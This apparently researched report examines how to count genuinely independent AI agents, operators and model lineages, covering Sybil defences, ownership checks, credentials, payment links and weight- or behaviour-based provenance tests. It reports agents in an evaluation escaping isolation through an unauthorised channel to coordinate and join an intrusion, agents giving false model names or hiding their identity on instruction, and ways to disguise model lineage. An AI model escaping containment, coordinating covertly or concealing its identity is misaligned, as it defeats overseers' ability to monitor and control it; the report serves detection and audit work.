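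Reilly calls the obvious abuse "plurality theater". Once companies must demonstrate plurality, the easiest way to do so is to set up shell participants, present sibling deployments as independent, and have parties under common control vouch for one another. He advises giving more weight to attempted takeovers and tested exits than to documents, because such operators are good at producing documents. That seems right. He also treats a complete-looking record signed by the agent's own side, without outside confirmation, as the strongest available sign of theater. That seems too harsh, because a small honest operator that couldn't afford an auditor would produce the same record.

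He also admits a larger gap: "Collusion is not addressed by this framework". Participants that each meet all five conditions can coordinate to act as one locus while being counted as several. Reilly thinks his conditions make this harder but says they do not detect it. Southbank and Eastbank, for instance, could privately agree to vote together, and every record about their agents would remain accurate.

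Agents may also start to coordinate without their operator's knowledge. Törnberg recounts an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, supposedly in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had a single operator, so this was not collusion between rivals, but it suggests that separation at the start is poor evidence of separation later. Reilly's sample record is valid for six months, far longer than these agents took to start coordinating.

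### Other proposals for a unit

Several other proposals from 2025 and 2026 define what should count as one agent or participant, though most have a narrower purpose than Reilly's.

The simplest unit is the registered agent. *SAGA* (2025), a security architecture for systems of agents, requires users to register every agent under a unique identity with a central provider, and concludes that this prevents Sybil attacks. It does stop an agent that copies itself from registering the copy, which has to use its parent's keys. But unique registration alone does not stop one user from registering a hundred agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) starts from a more realistic threat, a swarm of distinct agent identities that are each valid.

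Other proposals, like the root credentials that Reid and colleagues suggest, trace agents back to people. *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expired on 3 October 2026, anchors an agent's identity in the human who authorised it. The identity project World has a commercial system in beta. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, which relies on a press release, the system lets a verified person delegate a credential to an agent, which can then prove that a unique human backs it without revealing who.

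Counting the humans behind agents is a poor test of independence when the real participant is an organisation. If one Northbank employee authorised A and another authorised B, each agent could show that a different, real person had authorised it. A credential that hides who those people are would also hide that they work for the same bank.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats the problem as one of legal liability. In its opening story, a Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and the copies bring in agents built on other companies' models. Months later the FBI arrives because some agent in the group had used a defence contractor's network. The Claudes might be one agent or eighteen. The paper distinguishes "thin" identification, which connects each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts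 AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that a court can penalise the unit that misbehaved.

Their solution to both is the "A-corp", a kind of company that humans own and AIs run, with a digital certificate on every official action. They argue that the AIs in charge would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because a mistake could lose the company money and computing power. They expect badly organised A-corps to fail and each survivor to behave like one agent. They base this prediction on incentives, not experiments. Even if the prediction is right, someone who owned ten A-corps with different goals would own ten companies that could each legitimately be sued, but should still have only one vote among owners.

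Xia and colleagues treat how to define uniqueness for agents as an open problem and mention three possible bases: model fingerprints, operator attestations and staked collateral (a deposit that the agent's owner can lose). These would give different counts. Fingerprints would merge B, C and D, which run the same model. Accurate operator attestations would merge A and B. Collateral would merge none of them, and Northbank could keep both identities by paying two deposits. Xia and colleagues want uniqueness mainly so that blockchain organisations can limit votes and assign legal responsibility, and of the three, only operator attestations directly address those purposes.

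Törnberg tracks both operators and models. In MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI research agents that he designed and runs, lasting operators are held accountable, and the journal separately records which model produced each contribution. An editor can count operators when checking for favouritism and models when checking for shared errors.

The table shows how some of these units apply to the four agents.

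| Proposal | Unit | Count for A to D |
|---|---|---|
| *SAGA* | Registered agent | 4 |
| Beyer | Authorising human | Unknown without the names of the people |
| Reilly | Locus | 3: A, B, and C with D |
| Törnberg | Operator, with the model recorded separately | 3 operators and 2 models |
| Bara | Evidence root | 2 |

A tester who has chosen the right unit must still sort agents into it correctly. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) measured the effect of sorting errors when contributors earn credit for data that improves a model. They used the Shapley value, which credits each contributor with its average improvement to the result across every order in which contributors could join. A contributor who split its data among three identities raised its credit by 60 percent. The gain disappeared when they grouped the identities by true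 owner, but grouping by data source or by near-identical content left a gain of 61 percent. Those two groupings worked when the contributor also submitted copies of its data, presumably because copies resemble one another, while the parts of a split dataset may not.

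## Testing for a shared operator

In early 2026 Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, claimed 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, found that only about 17,000 people owned them, an average of about 88 agents each. While browsing the site as ordinary visitors, Wiz's researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every browser. Such a key is normally harmless, because the database's rules limit what its holder can read. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone with the key could read every table. One table, called "owners", held the personal details of more than 17,000 users.

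The average shows that the number of agents is a very poor guide to the number of owners. It does not show how evenly the agents were divided among the owners, and Wiz gives no figures for individual owners. If every owner had 88 agents, the effective number of owners would be 17,000. If 16,999 owners had one agent each and the last had the other 1.48 million, the average would still be 88, but the effective number would be 1.02. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* takes the ratio as a sign of "heavy centralization", which may be right but cannot be established from the ratio alone.

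Both numbers in the ratio are also unreliable. Wiz found that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and that a person could post as an "agent" without any AI. Each agent's record included a token for claiming ownership, which suggests that registering an agent and claiming it were separate steps. If so, some agents may have had no owner, and the owners would have had fewer than 88 each on average. On the other hand, a person with several email addresses could appear in the table several times.

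### Douceur's argument

Wiz could count owners only because Moltbook had left its records open. In 2002, Douceur imagined computers that know one another only through the messages they exchange. Such a computer can try to check whether two names belong to different machines by asking a trusted agency, running its own tests, or relying on names it has already accepted to vouch for them. Douceur showed that without an agency to keep a trusted record of who is who, the other two methods fail.

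A useful test must require something that one machine cannot supply twice at once, such as a fast reply, a large amount of storage or the solution to a puzzle. A typical puzzle is to find a number that, when put through a hash function with the tester's random data, gives a result beginning with 20 binary zeros. Finding such a number takes about a million attempts, but the tester can check it by running the function once.

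The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to solve in the time allowed, so a machine with 500 times the computing power can solve 500 puzzles and pass as 500 machines. Even this limit holds only if the tester tests all the names at once. If it tests them one after another, a single weak machine can pass under any number of names by solving one puzzle at a time.

Vouching makes Sybil attacks easier. If a computer accepts any newcomer that ten accepted names vouch for, an attacker that gets ten false names accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. A weaker attacker can still succeed if honest machines run their tests at different times. With 1,000 such machines, it can pass the first ten machines' tests under one name, the next ten under another, and so on, until it has 100 names that ten honest machines each vouch for.

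Identities therefore stay distinct only if all participants have nearly equal resources and the honest ones coordinate their tests so that everyone faces them at once. Douceur called these assumptions extreme and unrealistic. They are even less realistic for AI agents, whose operators can rent computing power by the minute. Even if the assumptions held, the tests would count machines rather than operators, so a company with 1,000 ordinary servers would pass 1,000 simultaneous tests without cheating.

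The remaining option is the trusted agency, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. The agency also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

Whether such an agency exists depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, shared environments whose members agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can check its own deployment records, and the members of a shared marketplace can appoint a certifier. On the open internet, a tester has to combine weaker evidence.

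### Legal and beneficial ownership

Evidence can more easily show that two agents share an operator than that they don't. Two agents that answer to the same company clearly have the same operator, but two agents with no visible connection may share an operator who hides it. Verified ownership records come closest to showing that operators are separate.

To test whether Southbank and Eastbank from the loan example are separate operators, an auditor would obtain each bank's company registration, trace its shareholders to living people (the beneficial owners) and look for anyone who appears in both chains. Because someone can control a bank's agent without owning the bank, the auditor would also ask who can instruct, alter or stop each agent, and check the answers against service contracts and lists of administrator accounts. If Southbank and Eastbank had both hired Northbank to run their agents,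 Northbank would operate all four.

People can hide from these checks. Many countries define a beneficial owner as someone with more than about 25 percent of a company. A person who owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 40 percent of Southbank has an indirect stake of 24 percent, so a check that only multiplies stakes would miss them. Nominees, who hold shares in their own names for someone else, can hide larger stakes. Official records have also become harder to use. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners to it.

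Shared ownership can also cause false merges. An investment fund might own 30 percent of both banks and have no say over either agent. To count operators, the auditor should group agents by who controls them and note common shareholders separately.

Nobody could test a million agents this way, but an auditor could test a random sample. Because the HHI is the probability that two random draws come from the same participant, the share of pairs in the sample with the same operator estimates it. A sample of 200 agents contains 19,900 pairs. If the auditor finds that 995 of those pairs share an operator, the estimated HHI is 0.05 and the effective number of operators is 20. This estimate weights every agent equally. To measure shares of activity, the auditor would sample actions instead of agents.

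### Credentials that limit agents per person

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has received only one such credential from the issuer. The issuer checks the person's passport, face or irises once. When the holder registers an agent, software combines the holder's secret with the platform's name to produce a code. The code is the same for every agent that person registers on that platform, so the platform can set a limit per person, such as five agents. The platform does not learn the person's name, and other platforms receive different codes.

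If the limit is five agents per person and the system works, 1,000 agents must have at least 200 people behind them. A list of names could not establish that, but there could still be fewer than 200 operators.

When humans vote online, a personhood check is useful because the person who passes it usually decides how to vote. With agents, one person can pass the check and another can write the instructions. The credential shows that a person backed the agent at registration, but that person may be following someone else's orders, so all 200 people could be employees of one bank. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman found hidden control of this kind even on a network meant for individual humans.

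Agents also make credentials easier to rent. Someone who rents out a credential for a website that scans faces may have to be present at every scan. If the credential is delegated to an agent, the owner needs to take part only once, and the agent can keep using it. If 200 people would each accept 10 dollars, and each credential backed five agents, an operator could have 1,000 "human-backed" agents for 2,000 dollars.

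Platforms can raise this price by making each person legally liable for what the agent does, or by accepting only credentials that also unlock something valuable, such as the holder's bank account. People with something to lose will ask for more money, but some will still accept an offer. One person can also collect a credential from each of several issuers unless the issuers compare records.

### Keys and payments

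Agents commonly prove their identity by signing messages with a private key. A tester can send each agent a fresh random message and ask for a signature. Two agents that sign with the same key have the same operator, or at least operators who can act in each other's name. Different keys provide almost no evidence of different operators, because a signature can't show that the signer has no other keys.

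Checking who can replace or cancel the agents' keys is more informative than counting the keys. Forty agents may have forty keys that a single administrator account can reset, which would be visible in a cloud provider's logs. An operator can evade this test by spreading its keys among several custodians. The test can also mistake a custodian's many unrelated clients for one party.

A key also stops identifying an operator once someone else has it. Moltbook's database held the keys of every registered agent, and Wiz reported that a single request could have hijacked any account. Until Moltbook fixed the vulnerability, a valid key was poor evidence of who was running an agent.

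Payments are harder to separate than keys, because somebody has to pay for the model and the hosting. A model provider may find that one card pays for forty accounts. On a blockchain, anyone can look up which account first funded a new one. An operator who wants to hide can use prepaid cards or withdraw the money from a large exchange, which pays many customers from the same few accounts.

Those shared accounts can also mislead investigators, who usually build groups by chaining links. If A shares a card with B, and B shares a funding account with C, they put all three in one group. Suppose 100 equally active agents belong to ten operators with ten agents each, so the effective number is 10. One mistaken link between two groups lowers it to 8.3. If all ten operators used the same exchange and investigators mistake its account for a private one, the effective number falls to 1. Investigators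 should therefore exclude exchanges and other shared payers before linking agents, and report the result with and without the weaker links.

### Charging for each identity

A platform can make extra identities expensive instead of finding out who is behind each one. An operator has no reason to create another identity if it costs more than it brings in. If the platform pays a welcome reward of 10 dollars for every new account, a registration fee above 10 dollars removes the gain.

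A stake, which the platform refunds if the identity behaves, has to be much larger than a fee. The operator loses only the interest on the money, plus the stake itself if the platform catches it. Let *v* be the value of an extra identity, *r* the interest rate over the period and *p* the probability of losing the stake. If the operator gets *v* whether or not the platform catches it, the break-even stake is

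*S* = *v* / (*r* + *p*)

At 5 percent annual interest, *r* is about 0.0042 for one month. For an identity worth 10 dollars, the stake must be 2,400 dollars if the platform never catches anyone, but only 96 dollars if it catches one false identity in ten. A stake therefore works mainly as a penalty for false identities that other tests detect.

For votes, the fee should instead be based on the value of a majority, because one extra vote may be worth little. An attacker needs 1,001 identities to outvote 1,000 honest agents. If winning is worth 50,000 dollars, the fee has to be about 50 dollars per identity to remove the profit. The honest agents then pay 50,000 dollars in total, roughly the whole value of the prize. If only 100 honest agents vote, the fee has to rise to about 495 dollars.

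A charge for each agent can also set the limit on identities per operator that the HHI's rough guarantee needs. Suppose a platform has 500 equally active agents and charges 50 dollars for each, and an auditor is confident that no operator would spend more than 1,000 dollars. If the auditor is right, no operator has more than 20 agents, and the effective number is at least 25. But an operator willing to spend 25,000 dollars could own all 500.

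The cost of opening an account is rarely enough by itself. Xia and colleagues cite measurements in which creating a simple smart-contract account on Ethereum used 381,489 gas, the unit in which the network charges for computation. If one unit of gas costs a billionth of an ether and an ether costs $3,000, the account costs about $1.14 to create. An operator can avoid this expense by using ordinary Ethereum accounts, which need no set-up transaction.

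### Links between accounts

Social-graph defences rest on the assumption that an attacker can easily create false accounts but can't easily get honest people to trust them. An attacker might have thousands of false accounts linked to one another but only a few links to honest accounts. SybilGuard, which Yu, Kaminsky, Gibbons and Flaxman published in 2006, relies on this shortage of links to honest accounts.

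In SybilGuard, each account sends out routes that pass from neighbour to neighbour. Every account pairs each incoming link with an outgoing one by a fixed random rule, so routes that enter by the same link stay together from then on. An honest account accepts a newcomer if their routes meet. Routes from honest accounts usually meet because honest accounts are well connected to one another. Routes from false accounts can reach the honest region only through the few links into it, and all routes that enter by the same link merge. This limits how many false accounts can be accepted through each link. SybilLimit, a 2008 successor, reduced this number by a factor of about 200 in its designers' experiments with a million accounts.

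A simple random walk that starts among honest accounts is more likely to reach an attacker's accounts when more links connect the two groups. Suppose honest accounts have 5,000 links among themselves and three to the attacker's accounts. While the walk is among honest accounts, each step has about a 0.03 percent chance of reaching the attacker's, and the chance over 30 steps is less than 1 percent. If there are 3,000 links to the attacker's accounts instead, the chance is 23 percent at each step, and the walk will probably reach them within three steps.

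The assumption of few links is plausible where people connect only with those they know, but much less so for agents that accept any correctly formatted request, since an attacker could obtain thousands of links in an afternoon.

Even where the assumption holds, these methods find poorly connected clusters, not shared operators. Two agents run by one person will both pass if each has many honest links, and an honest community with few outside links may fail. Links between operators, such as contracts or a long history of payments, would be harder to fake, but someone would first have to identify the operators.

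### What registries and signatures verify

ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard that helps agents find one another. Xia and colleagues describe it as a set of registries for identity, reputation and validation. ERC-8126, a related proposal, lets agents register themselves, verifies them in several layers and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. Outside blockchains, some AI companies sign the requests their agents send to websites.

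| Scheme | What it can establish | What one operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 identity registry | Which account owns a registered agent | Register many agents from many accounts |
| ERC-8004 reputation registry | Which account left a piece of feedback | Praise its own agent from other accounts |
| ERC-8004 validation registry | Which validator checked an agent's work, and the result | Set up a validator of its own |
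| ERC-8126 | An agent's risk score | Register many agents with good scores |
| Signed web requests | That the sender holds a particular private key | Publish several keys under different company names |

None of these schemes counts operators. According to the security notes in ERC-8004, Sybil attacks can inflate an agent's reputation. A buyer can reduce this risk by reading feedback only from reviewers whose operators it already knows. The schemes are also new. Xia and colleagues found that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents had reached final status, though they caution that many draft standards are already in use.

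A website checks a signed request by looking up the sender's public key, usually in a directory that the AI company publishes, and testing whether it matches the signature. According to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026), which summarises a study by the security company Thales, this lets sites separate approved agents from unverified automation. A valid signature can show, for example, that a request came from a particular company's shopping agent, but not which customer sent the agent or whether the same customer also sent the next twenty agents.

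AI companies do not all use the same verification method. Researchers at the security company Radware warned that attackers will impersonate whichever agent has the weakest verification, according to TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed*.

### Bots that borrow agents' names

Every program that visits a website sends a name, but an unsigned request contains no proof that the name is true. Several measurements from 2026 show one party using many such names.

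GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, studied traffic under six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, traffic under all six names came from the same 824 network addresses, in nearly equal volume for each name (see "Testing for shared infrastructure" for how far such evidence goes). None of the addresses was on the lists the four companies publish for their real crawlers. The visitors were looking for files that contain passwords and cloud keys.

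The six names also shared a technical fingerprint, but GreyNoise warns that this identifies the software making the requests, not the machine running it. Over 90 days, more than 1,500 program names had the same fingerprint, most of them belonging to ordinary browsers. Treating everyone who shared it as one visitor could therefore combine unrelated visitors.

Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports a similar pattern in one day of traffic to the network company's customers. Senders looking for private files made about 6.3 million requests under the false names of AI bots. The ten most common false names each accounted for around 500,000 requests, so the effective number of names was above ten. Yet about 1,600 addresses sent 94 percent of the requests, mostly as part of one campaign that rotated through a dozen names. If one operator controlled all of those addresses, the effective number of operators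 was at most 1.13.

In November, *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) described an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Attackers were trying stolen passwords in bulk, so every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The measurements come from Cequence, a company that sells protection against such traffic. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes another case, in which a single actor posed as 32 AI bots to hunt for credentials.

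The marketplace case shows that borrowed names can make a population look too concentrated as well as too plural. There were about one and a half times as many false visits as genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Grouping both sets by name would make the impersonated agent appear to have at least 60 percent of the traffic, however few of the genuine visits were its own. One name would then cover at least two operators, which breaks the condition for the observed HHI to be a lower bound.

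Cequence sells a remedy for the problem it measures, and its figures describe only the businesses it protects. Still, the volume of false traffic evidently varies widely with the kind of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that between 16 May and 15 November, Cequence blocked 37,917 visits from bots that searched for secrets under agents' names. The marketplace received more than ten times as many visits in one week from the password attack.

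Most agent traffic is probably genuine. Fastly found that most AI bot traffic on its network came from the companies named in the requests. TechIntelPro reports that DataDome, another bot-detection company, found the highest rate of forgery for Perplexity's crawler, at nearly 2.4 percent of requests. A name is therefore reasonable evidence for routine traffic statistics, but weak evidence when an attacker would gain from faking it.

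Pogorelec reports that Cequence also found traffic from a genuine agent at a telecom company, which presented itself as a desktop browser while it signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. When a new browser version came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but nearly all of the agent traffic switched within about 48 hours. This suggests that one operator was updating a whole fleet (see "Testing behaviour under adversarial conditions" for other synchronised changes).

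The apparent source was a personal agent that a consumer platform had launched the day before the traffic began. If so, the platform could alter or stop every agent in the fleet, while each customer could instruct only their own agent. An auditor should therefore count one operator when asking how many parties could shut down the traffic, but counting the fleet as one would be a false merge when asking how many people are shopping.

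## Testing for shared training lineage

To guard against a flaw in a model, a tester has to count lineages. Model names are a poor guide to lineage because developers often take someone else's base model, continue training it on their own data (fine-tuning), and release the result under a new name.

What a tester can establish depends on what the models' developers will share.

| Access | What the tester compares | Main gap |
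|---|---|---|
| Weights of both models | The numbers inside the two models | Misses models that learned from the same data or from each other's answers |
| Training records of one model, answers or text from the other | The second model's behaviour and the order of the first model's training data | Few developers publish the records |
| Answers only | The wording or behaviour of an unknown model and of known ones | Similar models are hard to tell apart, and operators can disguise them |

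### Comparing weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues developed a test of whether two sets of weights have a common origin.

The test relies on the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units. These are small calculations, thousands to a layer, whose results feed the next stage of the model. Swapping units 7 and 12, along with all their connections, leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Training starts from random weights that are equally likely in any order, and the usual training methods treat all units alike. Training is therefore just as likely to produce a shuffled copy of a model as the model itself.

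To compare two models of the same design, the tester measures how similar their weights are, unit by unit. The tester then shuffles the first model's units at random, say 99 times, and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, unit 7 in the first still resembles unit 7 in the second, so the original order scores far above every shuffle.

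The rank gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close between unrelated models. Ranking first among 100 gives a p-value of 0.01. The p-value is exact whatever data the developers used, and the proof needs assumptions about the training of only one of the two models. A developer can therefore test a stranger's model without trusting the stranger, though this guarantee covers only the risk of falsely linking unrelated models.

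A p-value threshold of 0.01 is too weak for a large population. An auditor who compares 1,000 unrelated models has 499,500 pairs to test. At a threshold of 0.01, about 5,000 pairs would look related by chance, enough to link nearly all the models into one group. At a threshold of one in a billion, the auditor should expect no false links.

Zhu and colleagues reach such thresholds with a faster version of the test. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, instead of shuffling, and checks how closely the pairing follows the original order. A standard formula turns the result into a p-value, and another combines the p-values from all the layers.

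They tried the tests on 21 public models that share the design of Llama, Meta's family of models with downloadable weights. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related. The faster version found all 69, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words) than its ancestor Llama 2, an increase of more than a third. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

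We can use the pair counts to calculate an effective number of lineages for this group. There are 441 ways to draw two models in order with replacement. In 21 of them both draws pick the same model, and in 138 they pick two different but related models. The HHI is therefore 159/441, or 0.36, which makes the 21 models equivalent to about 2.8 equally common lineages.

### Disguised and partly copied weights

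Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning. The model works as before, but its units are no longer in the same order as its ancestor's, so the exact test doesn't detect the shared lineage.

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that does not depend on the original order of the hidden units. In Llama and many similar models, each hidden unit multiplies a "gate" value by an "up" value. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that rearranging one set of values without rearranging the other in the same way would stop the model from working properly. The tester runs the same text through both models, pairs their units by gate values, and then pairs them again by up values. The two pairings agree if the models are related, and match only by chance if they are not.

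This test has no proof behind it, but it worked about as well as possible on the same 21 models. Its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and its score for every related pair was practically zero.

They also tried to defeat the test. They took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and replaced the block of hidden units in one of its 32 layers with a new block, twice as wide and filled with random weights. They then trained the new block to imitate the old one, and repeated the experiment for each layer. The test still linked Vicuna to Llama 2 every time, even when they applied it only to the replaced block. They replaced only one block at a time, so the result may not hold if every block is replaced.

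The second test also works on models of different sizes and designs, and can show which parts two models share. Meta made its 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by cutting down the larger Llama 3.1, and the test matched individual layers of the smaller model to the layers they came from. A related comparison found that StripedHyena shares only some of its parts with Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which has a different design. Anyone counting lineages has to decide how much two models must share to count as one. If the purpose is to guard against a common flaw, it is safer to count them as one, since the flaw may be in the shared part.

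The main limit of both tests is how they define independence. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random starting weights were chosen independently, even if both models were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's answers. To confirm that the tests behave this way, they trained two models of identical design on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. After 18 billion tokens, the tests still found no significant link at a threshold of 0.01. That result is correct by their definition, but a bank that wanted a second opinion would gain much less from the second model than the word "independent" suggests.

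These tests can therefore justify counting two models as one lineage, but they can't show that two models have separate lineages, so the resulting count is an upper limit. They also don't show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor, but this doesn't affect the count. The larger practical problem is that the tests require both models' weights, which the developers of most leading models keep secret.

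### Comparing behaviour with training records

A second test, from an overlapping team at Stanford, does not require either model's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses the fact that language models remember recent training data better than older data. A model therefore retains a faint record of the order of its training data, much as a palimpsest, a parchment that has been written over, retains faint traces of earlier writing.

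Suppose a developer suspects that an agent runs on a copy of her model. She takes a random sample of her training texts and measures the probability that the agent's model assigns to each one. If that model descends from hers, texts from late in her training run should tend to score higher than earlier ones. She then calculates the rank correlation between the scores and the training order.

Developers normally shuffle their training data, so a model with no connection to that training run can correlate with the order only by chance, even if it learned from the same texts in a different order. This protects against false links and makes the p-value exact, as in the first weight test.

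The correlation is tiny, between about 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. Some sentences are easier than others for any model to predict, so the test becomes roughly ten times more efficient if the developer first subtracts an unrelated model's scores for the same texts.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models whose training records are public. In all but six cases the p-value was about one in a hundred million or lower. The three weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text, so escaping the test this way also makes the model worse. They found no significant links when they compared fine-tuned OLMo models with the training records of the wrong OLMo generation. The test also revealed that a version of Pythia that researchers often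 use had apparently been trained on a different dataset from the one in its documentation.

The test still works if a service returns text without probabilities. The developer gives the model the opening words of each training text and checks whether it continues with the right word. With three million openings and one attempt at each, the p-value for an OLMo model was 0.00016.

Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that testing a model at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini in May 2025 would cost 179.20 dollars, which would typically give a p-value below 0.001. Each base model has its own training texts, so testing 1,000 agents against five possible base models would take 5,000 runs and cost about 900,000 dollars. Testing a random sample of 50 agents would cost about 45,000 dollars. The agents would also have to pass the openings of the training texts to their models unaltered, and an agent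 built to answer customers' questions may not do this.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches for cases where a tester has only text that an agent has already published. The first counts how often short word sequences from the text appear in each batch of training data, and checks whether later batches match more often. Even for an unmodified Pythia model, this took 1.28 million tokens to reach a median p-value of 0.025, and 19.2 million to reach 0.00026. No single social media account writes that much. The researchers suggest that a developer could use the method to estimate what fraction of a whole platform's text comes from their model. Plurality measures could then account for each base model's share of the activity without anyone having to identify the agents.

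The second approach repeats the last part of the training run several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the repeats. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With three existing versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. In the experiments with small models, the method lost its statistical power after fine-tuning on about 1 percent as many documents as the original training used.

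This test requires the training order, which commercial developers rarely publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that a developer could disclose part of it, such as the order in which the model read Wikipedia articles. Without any of a base model's training order, nobody can find the agents that descend from it, so a count based on this test would probably miss links among agents on the most popular commercial models.

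### Comparing answers

A tester without access to weights or records can only ask questions and compare the answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that this is less reliable than examining a model's internals, because answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Models with different origins can also give very similar answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied an earlier method, which counts how often two models choose the same words, to two versions of Pythia that developers had trained separately on nearly the same data. Their similarity score was 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between the first version and one of its own fine-tuned descendants. Most unrelated models scored between 0.5 and 0.65. The method would have classified the two Pythia versions as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness when comparing the probabilities that models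 assign to the next word. By that measure, the first Llama model was closer to Llama 2 than Code Llama was, although Code Llama descends from Llama 2 and the first Llama model does not.

Whether such a link is a mistake depends on the purpose. It is a mistake for someone enforcing a licence, who needs to know whether one developer copied another's weights and would be accusing an innocent party. But someone guarding against a common flaw might be right to treat two models with nearly the same training data as one, since similar answers are a useful warning even when the weights are unrelated.

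Most research on models' answers tries to identify which model produced them, which researchers call fingerprinting. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes a fingerprint, which comes from a model's natural characteristics, from a watermark, which someone embeds. The simplest use of fingerprinting is to check a supplier's claim. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes an audit in which a customer sends questions to a paid service and uses the answers to judge whether it is running the advertised model. More questions make the verdict more accurate, but the customer pays for each one. The paper is mainly about services that fake the expected fingerprint.

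Reported accuracy can be very high when there are few candidates and they differ a lot. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier classifier that told the models of five companies apart with 97 percent accuracy from text alone. Another system identified the right family for 98 percent of attacking agents from the commands they typed, but it covered only seven models, each from a different family, and one kind of task.

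Pasquini and colleagues tried to identify the model behind an AI agent attacking a computer system. This is harder because the defender cannot question the agent and sees only what it does. They built decoy services that offered something an attacker would want, such as passwords. To get it, an agent had to state which model it was running and write several short documents, for example a risk assessment or a log entry.

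Agents gave their true model name at some point in 89 percent of runs, but they also gave a false one in 32 percent. In one run, an agent running Grok 4.6 sent 123 requests under 41 different model names, though no one had told it to use any of them. Agents on 13 of the 15 models gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model, at least once. Pasquini and colleagues therefore discarded names that agents commonly borrow and accepted the first plausible name that remained.

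If an agent gave no usable name, the test relied on its writing. It counted the short letter sequences in the agent's documents, averaged the counts, and picked the known model with the most similar average. Names and writing together identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 percent of runs. Writing alone did so in 45 percent of runs on one decoy and 54 percent on another, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. Across the decoys, writing alone identified Grok 4.6 in 81 percent of runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21 percent.

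The writing seemed to reflect the model rather than the software around it. When Pasquini and colleagues tested the classifier on a harness it had never seen, its accuracy fell by at most four percentage points. They identified the harness by other means in 92 percent of runs across four harnesses. For example, some harnesses hide part of any password before the model reads it, so an agent that tries to log in with a shortened password reveals its harness. Identifying the model and the harness separately keeps a tester from mistaking two agents on the same popular harness for two agents on the same model.

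Counting lineages this way has two problems. First, the method identifies a model's version but not its ancestry. The 15 models included two versions each of GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek, so a population divided equally among the 15 would contain 12 brands, with an effective number of brands of 10.7. Second, the method only recognises models that the tester has already sampled. To count unknown models, a tester has to judge whether two agents run the same model. Pasquini and colleagues also tried a classifier that does this directly, but it worked less well on models outside its training set.

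Classification errors also distort the count. Suppose every agent in a population runs the same model, and a classifier recognises it half the time and otherwise picks one of 14 others at random. The measured effective number would be 3.7 instead of 1. With 90 percent accuracy, it would be 1.2. Errors therefore make a uniform population look diverse, which is more dangerous than the reverse when the concern is a flaw the agents share.

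### Agents that hide their model

Pasquini and colleagues also instructed agents on six models to conceal their identity and give one of three false names. The agents complied in 92 percent of runs. The accuracy of identifying models by name fell from 95 to 8 percent, and so did the accuracy of the combined method, because it accepts any plausible name. An operator could easily exploit this by running one model under all three false names in equal numbers. If 8 percent of its agents still gave the true name, a tester who relied on names would calculate an effective number of about 3.5.

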